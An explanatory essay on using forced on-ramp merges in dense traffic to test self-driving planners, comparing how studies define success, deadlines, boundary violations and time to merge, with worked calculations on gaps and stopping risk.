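# Forced merging into dense highway traffic as a test of self-driving planners: success criteria, time to merge and what they miss

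## Why forced merging is used to test self-driving planners

A forced merge is a lane change that a driver must complete before the current lane ends, often by getting another driver to make room. Most people encounter it on highway on-ramps at rush hour. In a self-driving car, the planner is the software that handles the merge by choosing the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. Researchers use forced merges to compare planners. They test each planner on dozens or hundreds of merges, nearly always in simulation, and report the share that succeeded and the average time the car took to merge.

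The usefulness of those two figures depends on how well forced merging tests a planner. The case for using it is good on the whole, but it depends on assumptions about speed and traffic that not every experiment meets.

### The ramp, the gap and the other driver

An on-ramp first runs beside the highway, separated from it by a barrier or a strip of ground. This physical separation ends at the hard nose. Painted lines usually extend the separation a little further, to the soft nose, and from there a car can cross. *SMART-Merge Planner* (Mohammadnejad, D'sa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Honda's research institute in the United States, divides the manoeuvre at these points. The car keeps its lane to the hard nose and then to the soft nose, begins to cross, moves into the main lane and settles in the middle of it.

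The merge lane lies between the soft nose and the end of the ramp. On a parallel ramp, it runs alongside the highway for a while as an extra lane. On a taper ramp, it narrows straight into the traffic lane, which leaves less choice about where to cross. *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schester and Ortiz, 2024) simulates a taper ramp.

Researchers call the self-driving car under test the "ego vehicle" and the lane it has to enter the "target lane". The ego vehicle must merge into the "gap", which is the free road between the "lead vehicle" in front and the "following vehicle" behind in that lane.

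An ordinary lane change has the same geometry as a forced merge, but Schester and Ortiz point out that highway lane changes generally have no time limit, while ramp merges do. A driver who wants to pass a lorry and finds the next lane full can stay put and try again in a minute.

A forced merge also differs from a merge that the vehicles arrange by radio, because the ego vehicle has only the other car's movements to guide it. In *Z-Merge* (2025), roadside units collect traffic information from the ramp, the merging area and the road before it, and a learned controller uses this to adjust gaps and lane changes together. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such radio-coordinated merges as coalition games, in which the vehicles share a payoff.

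Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) describe the problem in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*. The ego vehicle's lane is ending, and the traffic may not have a large enough gap. A driver in the target lane who notices the attempt will either proceed, so that the ego vehicle can only merge behind them, or yield and let it in ahead. Sensors can measure the positions and speeds that partly determine this choice, but not the driver's style, personality and mood, which also affect it.

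### The case for the test

In a forced merge, the car has to change lanes before the ramp ends. Schester and Ortiz give 256 metres as the ramp length that the US Department of Transportation recommends. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a car covers that in about ten seconds. Liu and colleagues assume that the sideways movement alone takes three seconds, which leaves about seven to pick a gap, match its speed and work out whether the driver behind the gap means to yield.

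A robotaxi that meets something unfamiliar on a city street can stop, which is generally acceptable at low speed, as Schester and Ortiz note, but stopping on a ramp delays the merge and makes it harder. Suppose the car halts at the end of the merge lane and can accelerate at 2 m/s², the limit Mohammadnejad and colleagues set for their car. It needs 12.5 seconds and 156 metres to get back to 25 metres per second, and a car approaching from behind at that speed covers 312 metres in the same time. Unless that driver brakes, the stopped car needs a gap more than 150 metres long, before any safety margin. Hesitating without stopping is also risky, because near the end of the ramp so few positions remain for a planner to consider that it may find no drivable path free of collisions, as Mohammadnejad and colleagues explain.

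Heavy traffic does not have gaps of that size, and often has no usable gap at all. Schester and Ortiz spaced the cars in their tests 0.8 seconds apart, which they call aggressive but realistic because most drivers prefer at least 0.6 seconds. At 25 metres per second, 0.8 seconds is 20 metres of road. For a car 4.5 metres long to merge with 0.8 seconds on either side, the gap has to grow by 24.5 metres, to 44.5. If the following driver slows at a mild 1 m/s², this takes seven seconds, which is just within the time available on the ramp, but if that driver holds speed, the gap does not grow.

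A planner can therefore fail in two opposite ways. Liu and colleagues describe an overly conservative planner that yields to every driver, including those trying to yield to it, until the lane runs out. An overly aggressive one cuts in on drivers who mean to proceed, and crashes. Forced merging is useful as a test mainly because an observer can count both outcomes. Too much caution on a ramp ends in a missed merge, whereas on an open road it only delays the car by a few minutes and goes unnoticed.

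Liu and colleagues tested their planner on 198 merges from recorded traffic on US Highway 101, and it completed 193. It ran out of lane in four of the other five and hit another car in the fifth. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not react, so the test was harsher in one respect than a real merge. The researchers attributed the failures mainly to the planner holding back because it could not predict another driver's intentions with enough confidence, or to traffic that left no safe space to enter.

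### The freezing robot

Trautman's doctoral thesis at Caltech, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), describes a form of excess caution in robots that move among pedestrians, called the "freezing robot problem". Once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a way through usually exists.

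Trautman argues that robots freeze in crowds because their forecasts ignore how people respond to the robot, not because the forecasts are uncertain. When forecasts are uncertain, the areas where each person might be in a few seconds soon cover the floor. But a robot given each person's exact future path can still freeze, for example when several people come towards it shoulder to shoulder, leaving no room between them. People in such a group would often shift to let the robot through, but a forecast that ignores the robot cannot include that movement.

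The same thing happens on a ramp. Let H be everything the planner has observed so far, X a path it could take, and Y the paths the other cars will take. A planner that treats the other cars' paths as independent of its own uses p(Y | H), the probability of Y given H. In the example above, it predicts that two cars 20 metres apart will still be 20 metres apart in ten seconds, so every X that enters the lane breaks the 0.8-second rule. The only paths left stay on the ramp and end in braking. An interaction-aware planner uses p(Y | H, X). Its forecast can include a following driver who slows because the ego vehicle has started to edge across, which makes some of the merging paths acceptable.

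Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019) applied the argument to cars in *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They write that standing still may be the only collision-free plan a traditional method can find in dense traffic, and that perfect predictions of each car would not be enough to change this. They built a benchmark on this idea, in which the ego vehicle must change lanes before a dead end, among cars that are 4 metres long and start only 0.5 to 3 metres apart. The ego vehicle cannot fit into any of those gaps until another driver makes room. It also cannot wait for the queue to pass, because the researchers arranged the traffic to keep cars in the target lane for the whole 40 seconds of a run.

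Some planners don't forecast what others will do. They assume only limits on how others can move, and plan for the worst case within those limits. This is safe in theory, but *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes it as a known cause of freezing in dense crowds. The paper also notes that a planner that relies on a model of other people's behaviour can lose its protection against collisions as soon as somebody behaves differently.

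Trautman's evidence comes from 488 runs in a university dining hall at peak hours, with close to one person per square metre. The planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that had one. This does not fit a simple trade-off between caution and safety, since the planner that expected no help was the more dangerous one. The reasoning about forecasts also applies to highways, but the figures do not, because pedestrians can step aside in a moment and a bump does little harm.

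### The planners

The simplest design is predict-then-plan. The planner forecasts where the other vehicles will go, sometimes as several possible futures with a probability for each, and then looks for a path through the traffic. These planners freeze because their forecast doesn't change with the path the ego vehicle takes.

Model predictive control is a method of computing a plan, and almost any of the other approaches can use it. Several times a second, the planner computes the best path over a short horizon, follows only the beginning of it, and repeats the calculation with new observations.

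Game-theoretic planners treat the merge as a game between drivers who each pursue their own goals. Liu and colleagues classify every nearby driver as a leader, who proceeds, or a follower, who yields. Their planner starts by giving each driver even odds of being either, then updates the odds based on how the car moves. It compares 162 candidate paths, excludes any that it estimates have more than a 10 percent chance of a collision or of leaving the road, and picks the one with the best expected score for safety, progress and comfort. In a demonstration, it slowed down and merged behind all three drivers when they were leaders, and sped up and merged ahead when they were followers.

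Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* that the computation in the game-theoretic approach grows quickly with the number of cars, and that human drivers do not maximise their payoffs as consistently as the theory assumes.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to drive by trial and error against a numerical score. Saxena and colleagues scored their program on keeping to the middle of the target lane at the right speed, controlling the car smoothly, and changing lanes in good time before the dead end. Their program had no explicit model of other drivers, and it learned to edge repeatedly into the target lane until a space appeared. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) examined how such a program can use information about how cooperative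 other drivers are. Liu and colleagues object that safety in these systems is usually one term in the score rather than a hard limit.

A last group of planners probes other drivers' intentions. A human driver who inches towards the next lane is partly testing whether the car behind will drop back. Mustafa and colleagues wrote a planner that does something similar. It samples many candidate paths, predicts how the other cars would respond to each, and counts uncertainty about those responses as added collision risk. It therefore tends to favour paths that make the other driver's intention clear.

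### What happens in a run

Most of these experiments use closed-loop simulation, in which the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next. In the typical set-up used by Mohammadnejad and colleagues, a commercial simulator, CarMaker, tracks every vehicle. Ten times a second, the planner receives the current situation and sends a path for the next five seconds to a controller, which turns it into steering, acceleration and braking. The simulator moves the ego vehicle accordingly and moves the other cars by their own driving rules, under which they may or may not slow down for it.

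A 13-second merge takes about 130 plans, and each one changes the conditions for the next. This matters for the freezing problem because edging forward helps a planner only if the simulated driver behind can respond. The run ends when the car merges, hits something, leaves the road, or runs out of lane or time, though studies differ on the exact conditions.

The best direct evidence on whether such a test separates planners as the argument predicts comes from Mustafa and colleagues. They built five planners with the same prediction model and optimisation method, so the planners differed only in how they handled other drivers. In a merge into an adjacent lane, the predict-then-plan version succeeded in 37.5 percent of runs and the probing version in 75 percent. (The paper reports 20 runs for each planner, but 37.5 percent of 20 is 7.5; all five percentages in that comparison fit 16 runs.)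 In an on-ramp merge, the probing version took 8.3 seconds and had no collisions. The predict-then-plan version was slower, at 11.5 seconds, and still collided in two of 20 runs. The other three planners, which allowed for other drivers' reactions but handled the uncertainty less fully, collided in three, four and five runs.

These numbers are small, and the best-performing planner was the researchers' own design. Still, the results fit expectations. The planner that ignored its influence on other vehicles mostly failed to merge, and the planners that relied too readily on other vehicles to yield collided with them.

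### Where the case is weaker

In those on-ramp runs the ego vehicle averaged between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second, between a walking and a jogging pace. Saxena and colleagues set their traffic to between 2 and 5 metres per second. A stopped car that accelerates at 2 m/s² reaches 5 metres per second in 2.5 seconds and about 6 metres, so waiting carries little of the danger it does at 90 km/h. In traffic this slow, waiting counts as a failure mainly because the researchers chose a time limit.

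At highway speed, by contrast, stopping is dangerous, but the gaps, though uncomfortably short, are long enough for a car to fit. The two reasons for using forced merging as a test, the danger of stopping and the lack of space, are therefore strongest at different speeds, and results from a traffic jam do not show how a planner handles a fast merge.

Not every merge in a forced-merge test is forced. Mohammadnejad and colleagues ran one set of 50 cases in which the spacing between cars ranged from 0.25 to 3 seconds at 55 km/h. Three seconds at that speed is about 46 metres, which is enough room for a car to merge without forcing its way in.

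Their planner also poses a problem for the theory. It predicts that other cars will keep their lane and speed, an assumption that should make it freeze, yet it merged in all 210 runs. One likely reason is that it penalizes closeness to a moving car but does not forbid it, so a large enough penalty for staying on the ramp can outweigh it. Another is that many of the cases had room to spare. The published results do not show how much each contributed. Either way, a planner can pass a forced-merge test without any model of how other drivers respond.

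Mohammadnejad and colleagues added the heavy penalty for staying on the ramp specifically for this manoeuvre, along with a special rule for choosing speed. When they replaced the speed rule with the posted limit, success in their set of 160 cases fell from 100 to 88.75 percent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) likewise changes its scoring for on-ramps, so that 30 percent of the score in a collision-free step comes from a term for completing the merge. A car can reasonably have a special mode for ramps, but a high score on a merging test then measures that mode and gives little evidence about the rest of the driving.

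Lane changes and merges together account for only about 1.7 percent of traffic deaths, according to a figure cited in *Z-Merge*. Recent problems with robotaxis on freeways have also arisen outside merging. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered an active construction closure and one tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic, Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

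Earlier in the year, the company had recalled 3,871 cars over similar failures. In some cases, cars had driven onto closed on-ramps, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. A merge test cannot catch that mistake because it starts with the car on an open ramp.

Forced merging is useful for comparing planners. Researchers can give every planner the same ramp, the same starting positions and the same rules for the other drivers, and repeat the run as often as they like, which is impossible on a public road. If one planner freezes where another merges, the difference is due to the planners. A failure is also relevant to other situations that require the same negotiation over space, such as unprotected left turns and narrow passages.

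How far a ranking from merging applies to other maneuvers is less certain. Mustafa and colleagues also tested their five planners on a left turn across oncoming traffic. The probing version again came out best, but the order of the other four changed. The planner that had collided most often on the ramp, in five of 20 runs, had the fewest deadlocks of those four at the left turn.

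## What counts as a successful merge

Liu and colleagues reported 193 successes in 198 merges, counting a merge as successful if the car entered the lane without hitting anything or reaching the end of the ramp. Most studies of forced merging use some version of that rule. They differ over where the road ends, how long the car may take and how long it must drive without incident afterwards, so the same attempt can pass in one paper and fail in another.

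Most of the rules combine three conditions. For each run, let

- C = 1 if the ego vehicle touches no other vehicle, and 0 if it does;
- B = 1 if it commits no boundary violation, meaning that it never touches or crosses the edge of the road it may use, and 0 if it does;
- M = 1 if it enters the target lane before the deadline, and 0 if it does not, which is a missed merge.

The result of a run is S = C × B × M, and the success rate is the average of S over all runs. If any factor is zero, the run fails, so S is 0 whether the car hit a lorry at 90 km/h, brushed the edge of the road with one tyre or was still waiting on the ramp when time ran out.

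Multiplying the conditions stops a planner from getting a good score by doing nothing. Saxena and colleagues tried two standard rule-based driver models, one for following the car ahead and one for changing lanes, but left both out of their results because they rarely began a lane change in such dense traffic. A car that never leaves its lane has few chances to hit anyone, so these models might have looked excellent on a count of collisions alone, but they would score close to zero with M in the product.

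The drawback is that opposite faults can both lower the success rate. Saxena and colleagues also tested a planner that checks part of its intended path for collisions and brakes fully if it finds one. It drove into other cars when it checked too little of the path and froze when it checked too much. An engineer who sees only a low success rate can't tell whether the planner should check more of the path or less.

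Mohammadnejad and colleagues also report a single rate. When they replaced their speed rule with the posted limit, 18 of 160 runs failed, but they do not say how many of the 18 were collisions, boundary violations or missed merges. They explain that the car drove close to the speed limit when it should have adapted to the traffic, which could explain any of the three. They name the type of failure for only one variant, in which they switched off the penalty for closeness to moving cars. That planner collided so often that they left its results out.

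### The rules side by side

Three further studies show how far the rules vary. In *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) took 75 real merges filmed by drone at one spot on a German highway and replaced each merging vehicle with a simulated one controlled by their planner. A run succeeded if the vehicle merged by the end of the ramp without a collision.

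*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counts a run as a success if the car safely reaches its goal with a total "cost" below 0.5. The cost is the sum of penalties for collisions, risky behaviour and unexpected decisions, such as steering back towards the ramp after merging.

In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Liu (2026) ran 500 random starting situations and report the share in which the ego vehicle collided and the share in which dense traffic kept it from getting past the merge point. They report no combined success rate.

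| Study | Collisions | Edge of the road | Deadline | After entering the lane | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadnejad and colleagues | None allowed | No contact | 100 s | Must complete the manoeuvre | One success rate |
| Saxena and colleagues | None between the ego vehicle and others | Must not drive off the roadway | 40 s, and a dead end 5 to 40 m ahead | Must stay in the lane for 5 s | One success rate |
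| Li and colleagues (2023) | None allowed | Not in the stated rule | End of the ramp | No stated condition | One success rate |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | None allowed | Not in the stated rule | End of a 70 m merge zone | Must reach the goal with a cost below 0.5 | Success rate and collision rate |
| Yan and Liu | Only those involving the ego vehicle | Not tested | Must pass the merge point | No stated condition | Collision rate and failure rate |
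| Mustafa and colleagues | Reported for the on-ramp | No stated condition | No stated limit | No stated condition | Merge rate in one scenario, collision rate in another |

Of the conditions for success, the one on the road's edge varies most. In Yan and Liu's experiments, the planner controls only acceleration and braking, so the car cannot steer off the road. The planner in Li and colleagues (2023) draws a box with a safety margin around each vehicle, and its reward drops to zero if the ego vehicle's box overlaps another box or the road boundary. But their definition of a failed run mentions only collisions and the end of the ramp. All 75 runs passed, and a reader can't tell whether the car touched the edge in any of them.

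Mustafa and colleagues report different measures for different scenarios. For the merge into an adjacent lane, they give only a merge rate. Their planner merged in 75 percent of runs, but the rate doesn't show whether the car crashed or just waited in the others. For the on-ramp, they give only a collision rate, and a rate of zero doesn't show that every car merged. They report both kinds of failure only for the left turn across traffic, where the predict-then-plan version collided in 5 percent of runs and got stuck in 15 percent.

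Under the rule in Li and colleagues (2025), a car can fail even if it merges without touching anything. The penalty for risky behaviour applies when forecasts show that the car is likely to run out of road or collide, or when another car is blocking the target lane, defined as being within 5 metres lengthwise at nearly the same speed. In medium traffic, a learned planner called Dueling DQN succeeded in 94.3 percent of runs, collided in 0.5 percent and failed without a collision in the remaining 5.2 percent.

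It is unclear how strictly the researchers applied the limit. The paper reports that more than 40 percent of this planner's costs were above 0.5. If those costs all came from test runs, the success rate would have been below 60 percent, but the lowest rate the paper reports for this planner is 87 percent.

### How the deadline changes the score

The deadline for a merge can be a place or a time. On a real ramp it is the end of the merge lane, so a shorter lane makes the deadline stricter. In the simulation by Li and colleagues (2025), the merge zone is 70 metres long and cars start at 17 to 27 metres per second. A car that holds its starting speed crosses the zone in 2.6 to 4.1 seconds, compared with about ten seconds on the 256-metre ramp described earlier.

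A time limit mostly limits how long a slow or stationary car can wait to merge. At 55 km/h, a car covers more than 1.5 kilometres in the 100 seconds that Mohammadnejad and colleagues allow, far more than the length of any ordinary ramp.

Their own figures show how much the time limit can matter. In the 50 cases with varying traffic density, the version of their planner without the special penalty for staying on the ramp passed every run, with an average merge time of 36.91 seconds. No run can have lasted more than 100 seconds, so at least five must have taken longer than 30 seconds to produce that average. (If only four had, the average could not have exceeded 35.6 seconds, even if all four had lasted the full 100.) A 30-second limit, the horizon Yan and Liu used in training, would have cut the success rate from 100 percent to at most 90 percent, with no change in the driving.

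A long time limit can also let a planner succeed without forcing its way in. For example, a 200-metre queue moving at 4 metres per second takes 50 seconds to pass the ramp. A planner that waits for the queue to pass fails under a 40-second limit but succeeds under a 100-second limit. The benchmark by Saxena and colleagues rules this out because its traffic never clears within the time limit.

The deadline also affects the collision rate. For example, a planner might always wait 30 seconds and then force its way in, crashing one time in ten. With a 40-second limit, it would succeed in 90 percent of runs and collide in 10 percent, but a 25-second limit would end every run before it tried to merge, so it would have no successes and no collisions. A shorter deadline can therefore lower the collision rate without making the planner any safer, so collision rates from different studies shouldn't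 be compared without checking their deadlines.

### When the car is in the lane

A study also has to define when the car has entered the lane. Li and colleagues (2023) assume that a lane change covers 3.5 metres sideways in four seconds. If a car 1.8 metres wide starts in the middle of the ramp lane and moves across at a steady rate, its side reaches the line after about 1 second and its centre crosses after 2. The whole car is over the line after 3 seconds and in the middle of the new lane after 4.

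At 25 metres per second, a car travels 75 metres in the three seconds between first touching the line and reaching the middle of the lane. Near the end of a ramp, it could meet the deadline under one definition and miss it under another. Mohammadnejad and colleagues use one of the stricter definitions, treating the merge as still under way while the car is in the main lane but off-centre.

Some collisions happen just after the ego vehicle merges. Suppose it enters at 20 metres per second, 15 metres ahead of a car doing 25. If neither changes speed, they collide three seconds later. A test that ends at the moment of entry records a success, but the five-second hold that Saxena and colleagues require would catch the crash. At these constant speeds, the hold would catch a collision with any following car that starts less than 25 metres behind.

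The hold time complicates the main comparison in their paper. Their learned planner had to stay in the lane for five seconds, while a rival that combined predicted paths with model predictive control only had to enter it. Among aggressive drivers, the rival scored 81 percent and the learned planner scored 80. If just 2 percent of the rival's runs had ended in a crash within five seconds of entry, it would have scored lower than the learned planner under the five-second requirement. The paper notes the looser condition but gives no figure for what happened after entry.

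A longer hold isn't always better, because a collision after half a minute in the lane has more to do with ordinary lane-keeping than with the merge. Five seconds is a reasonable compromise. Comparing a planner's scores with and without the hold would show how many of its merges were unsafe at the moment of entry.

### Which edge, and how much of the car

How strict the boundary condition is depends on whether touching the edge is enough to fail. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. Under the rule used by Mohammadnejad and colleagues, touching the edge of the road fails the run, so a drift of 0.85 metres is enough. Saxena and colleagues' condition is driving off the roadway, which could mean a drift of 1.75 metres if only the centre of the car has to cross the edge, or 2.65 metres if the whole car does.

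Success also depends on which line counts as the edge. A car that cuts across the painted lines a few metres before the soft nose breaks a traffic rule but may not endanger anyone. At the outer side of the ramp, the edge may be a concrete barrier or a paved shoulder. A simulator that contains only lane boundaries treats painted lines, barriers and shoulders alike.

The planner in Mohammadnejad and colleagues gives an infinite penalty to any path that leaves the road, so it never chooses one. If the car still crosses the road boundary, it may have failed to follow its planned path, or the planner may have run out of permitted paths. Both faults are serious, and a planner that only steers close to the edge has neither, so it would help to report boundary violations separately.

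### Cases the rules handle badly

Suppose the ego vehicle finds no gap and stops a few metres before the end of the ramp, without hitting anything or crossing a line. After a minute, a gap opens and it merges. Mohammadnejad and colleagues would record a success, but Saxena and colleagues would record a failure because the merge took longer than their 40-second limit. The result is unclear under the rule in Li and colleagues (2023), because the vehicle never reached the end of the ramp. Under the rule in Li and colleagues (2025), the run could fail despite the merge, because a forecast that the vehicle will run out of road adds to the cost.

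Steering onto the shoulder is harder to judge. For example, a driver in the target lane may accelerate while the ego vehicle is halfway in, forcing it to swerve back across the ramp and onto a paved shoulder to avoid a crash. Most passengers would prefer that to a crash, but under a strict boundary condition B is 0 and the run scores the same as a collision. Engineers who tune a planner only for its success rate therefore have no reason to make it prefer the shoulder.

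It makes sense to count shoulder use as a fault, though not necessarily one as bad as a collision. The shoulder in a simulator is usually clear, but a real one may hold a broken-down car or debris, so a planner that learned to use it freely would be dangerous. A test could record a swerve onto the shoulder as a boundary violation and note whether it prevented a crash.

If a car hits the ego vehicle from behind, C is 0 regardless of who is to blame. Suppose the ego vehicle enters 15 metres ahead of a car that is 5 metres per second faster. If the driver behind takes one second to react, 10 metres remain, and gentle braking at 1.25 m/s² is enough to avoid contact. A driver who fails to brake that much bears much of the responsibility. If the ego vehicle instead enters 10 metres ahead of a car that is 10 metres per second faster, the gap closes before the driver can react.

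The distinction matters most where the surrounding traffic can't respond to the ego vehicle. In the 75 filmed merges, the other cars follow their recorded paths. Yan and Liu tested their planner against three kinds of traffic, one of which holds its speed whatever happens. In these settings, a collision from behind may be due more to the traffic model than to the planner. Leaving out all such collisions would be worse than counting them, because a planner that cuts in on people would go unpenalized. A fairer method is to calculate how hard the following driver would have had to brake, and to leave out the collision only when that braking is well within ordinary driving.

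The ego vehicle can also cause a crash without being part of it. If the following driver brakes hard to let it in and the next car runs into that driver, the ego vehicle has still merged without a collision of its own. Yan and Liu end a training run when any two vehicles collide, but the collision rate in their tests covers only crashes involving the ego vehicle. Saxena and colleagues' condition, as worded, also covers only those crashes. Mohammadnejad and colleagues' phrase "without any collisions" could include crashes between other vehicles, but they do not specify whether it does.

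### Whether a missed merge is as bad as a collision

A single success rate counts a collision and a missed merge as equal failures. Suppose planner A collides in 1 percent of runs and never misses a merge, while planner B never collides but misses the merge in 5 percent. A's success rate is 99 percent and B's is 95, but few people would choose to ride with A if a missed merge only meant a delay.

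To make the comparison explicit, let c be the collision rate, m the rate of missed merges, and w the number of missed merges that are as bad as one collision. The loss per run is then

L = w × c + m.

This is 0.01w for A and 0.05 for B, so B is better whenever w is greater than 5. Using the success rate is the same as setting w to 1, so that a crash counts the same as a wait.

*Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (Knaup, D'sa and colleagues, 2025) describes another planner that probes other drivers' intentions. It minimises an expected total cost, which adds up a cost for each step and one for the final state and can include penalties for collisions. Anyone who builds such a planner has to decide how much delay to accept to avoid a given risk of a crash. If a test reports only a success rate, its results reflect a different trade-off between delay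 and crash risk from the one the designers chose.

The medium-traffic results of Li and colleagues (2025) are close to the example of A and B. Alongside Dueling DQN, they tested a conventional planner that searches a grid of candidate paths. The conventional planner succeeded in 99.0 percent of runs and collided in the other 1.0 percent. Dueling DQN succeeded in 94.3 percent, collided in 0.5 percent and failed in other ways in 5.2 percent. It is the better planner if a collision is more than about ten times as bad as its other failures (5.2 divided by the 0.5-point difference in collision rates).

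This comparison is only suggestive. In 400 runs, the two collision rates mean four crashes and two, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper also gives no cost figures for the conventional planner, whose runs may not have faced the same limit. Still, the collision counts do not support concluding from the success rates alone that Dueling DQN was clearly the worse planner.

In the left-turn test, the planner that Mustafa and colleagues designed had no collisions and got stuck in 5 percent of runs, fewer of each than any of the other four planners, so it comes first for any value of w. This is a good reason to publish the two rates separately, because readers can then see when one planner is better on both without having to agree on how bad a crash is.

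One can argue for keeping a single number because it needs no debatable weight and does not reward excessive caution. With a very large w, a missed merge counts for so little that the best-scoring planner is one that never leaves the ramp, which is the problem forced merging is meant to expose.

The weight also depends on how dangerous it is to recover from a missed merge. If q is the probability that a missed merge leads to a collision later, B's loss becomes 0.05 + 0.05qw. When q is 10 percent, B's misses eventually cause collisions in 0.5 percent of runs, and B is better than A only if w is greater than 10. When q is 20 percent, B causes as many collisions as A and also delays people, so it is worse for every w.

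### Getting going again from a standstill

On a fast road it can be very dangerous. The gap of more than 150 metres mentioned earlier comes from a short calculation. The car has stopped at the end of the ramp and pulls into the lane, accelerating at a. The next car in the lane is a distance D behind it and holds a speed v. After t seconds, the distance between them is

D + ½at² − vt.

The distance between the two cars is smallest when their speeds are equal, at t = v/a, when it is D − v²/(2a). If the car behind does not brake, D must therefore exceed v²/(2a) to avoid contact. For a = 2 m/s² and v = 25 m/s, that is 156 metres, or a headway of 6.25 seconds.

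At exactly that distance, the following car would end up touching the merging car's rear bumper. Leaving 0.8 seconds between them raises the required distance to 176 metres. A cooperative driver behind lowers it, and the last column of the table assumes that this driver reacts after one second and then brakes at 2 m/s².

| Speed of the traffic | Distance needed if the driver behind holds speed | The same as a headway | Distance needed if the driver behind brakes |
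|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 6 m | 1.25 s | 5 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 56 m | 3.75 s | 35 m |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 156 m | 6.25 s | 90 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 225 m | 7.5 s | 127 m |

The distance grows with the square of the speed. In traffic as slow as that in the benchmark by Saxena and colleagues, a missed merge is mainly a delay, and counting it as equal to a collision overstates how bad it is, although collisions are also milder at that speed. At 90 km/h, even a driver who reacts promptly and brakes has to be 90 metres back, so a planner that stops at the end of the ramp leaves its passengers with no quick way out.

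If cars pass at random, one every two seconds on average, a stopped car would wait an average of about 37 seconds for a headway of 6.25 seconds. The wait is longer in heavy traffic, where cars are spaced more evenly than at random and long gaps are rarer. Since 37 seconds is close to the 40-second limit and well under the 100-second one, the choice between those limits would often decide whether a car that stopped and then recovered in moderately busy traffic counts as a success.

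General standards for automated driving treat stopping as an acceptable fallback. In SAE International's J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, a "minimal risk condition" is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition is not specific to merging, and it allows the car either to stop in its own path or to make a longer manoeuvre out of traffic. A car that stops at the end of a ramp and stays there may have reached this state, although it would fail a merge test.

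Where the car stops matters a lot, because it can use any ramp left ahead of it to accelerate. A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² over 50 metres reaches 14 metres per second. If it then joins traffic moving at 25 metres per second, the next car has to be only 29 metres behind to avoid contact, instead of the 156 metres needed when merging from a standstill. With 100 metres of ramp, the car reaches 20 metres per second and the gap needed falls to 6 metres, though that is far too close to be comfortable. A planner that detects early that it has no gap and stops near the start of the merge lane loses some time, but still has room to accelerate before merging later.

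None of the rules in the comparison distinguishes that planner from one that keeps trying to merge until the last metre. A paved shoulder beyond the end of the ramp could provide the same room, but using it would count as a boundary violation. If researchers recorded where the car stopped and how fast it was going when it entered the lane, they could tell which missed merges were harmless and which left the car stranded beside fast traffic.

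## What time to merge measures and what it shows

A success rate does not distinguish a planner that merges at the first safe opportunity from one that waits until the last few metres of the ramp. To tell them apart, researchers also report the time to merge, measured from a stated start of the run to a stated point at which the merge counts as complete, and usually averaged over many runs.

### Where the clock starts and stops

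The time to merge, T = t_end − t_start, depends on which two moments researchers choose. *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) identifies three starting points and four end points in earlier research on human drivers, which makes at least 12 definitions. The clock may start when the vehicle gets on the ramp, when it reaches the lane beside the highway, or when the driver is ready to steer across. It may stop when the vehicle enters the main lane, when its centre crosses the line, when it reaches the middle of the lane, or after it has driven there steadily for a while. In simulations, the clock can also start at the beginning of the run, which researchers can place anywhere.

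In an invented example, a car merges at a steady 20 metres per second. The run begins at 0 seconds. The car gets on the ramp at 3 seconds and reaches the soft nose, where it can first cross, at 8 seconds. It drives beside the traffic for four seconds while the planner looks for a gap, then starts to steer at 12 seconds. Its side touches the line at 13 seconds, its centre crosses at 14, and it reaches the middle of the new lane at 16. By 21 seconds it has stayed there for five seconds.

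| Clock starts | Side touches the line | Centre crosses the line | Middle of the lane | Five seconds in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 13 s | 14 s | 16 s | 21 s |
| Ramp entrance | 10 s | 11 s | 13 s | 18 s |
| Soft nose | 5 s | 6 s | 8 s | 13 s |
| Start of steering | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 9 s |

The same merge takes from 1 to 21 seconds, depending on how its start and end are defined. Three pairs of definitions give 13 seconds, so two papers could report the same time for very different driving.

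If the planner had hesitated beside the traffic for four more seconds, every figure in the first three rows would rise by four seconds. The last row would stay the same because its clock starts only after the hesitation ends. The change is easiest to see with a clock that starts at the soft nose, where the time until the car's centre crosses the line would rise by two thirds, from 6 to 10 seconds. With a clock that starts at the beginning of the run, it would rise from 14 to 18 seconds.

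Li and colleagues at Tongji measure time to merge from the soft nose to the centre crossing, partly because it is hard to tell from a recording when a driver is ready to steer. However, a car may slow down before the soft nose to let a queue pass, and this measurement leaves out that delay. Reporting the time from the start of the run as well as from the soft nose would include it.

Measuring time to merge requires a rule for abandoned attempts. Klitzke, Gimm and colleagues (2021), in *Extraction and Analysis of Highway On-Ramp Merging Scenarios from Naturalistic Trajectory Data*, divide a merge into four states: driving in the middle of the lane, approaching the line, crossing it and changing into the new lane. They point out that a driver may misjudge another car's speed, start to cross and then go back to the ramp. If the clock stops when a car first touches the line, it can stop during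 such an attempt, before the real merge has begun.
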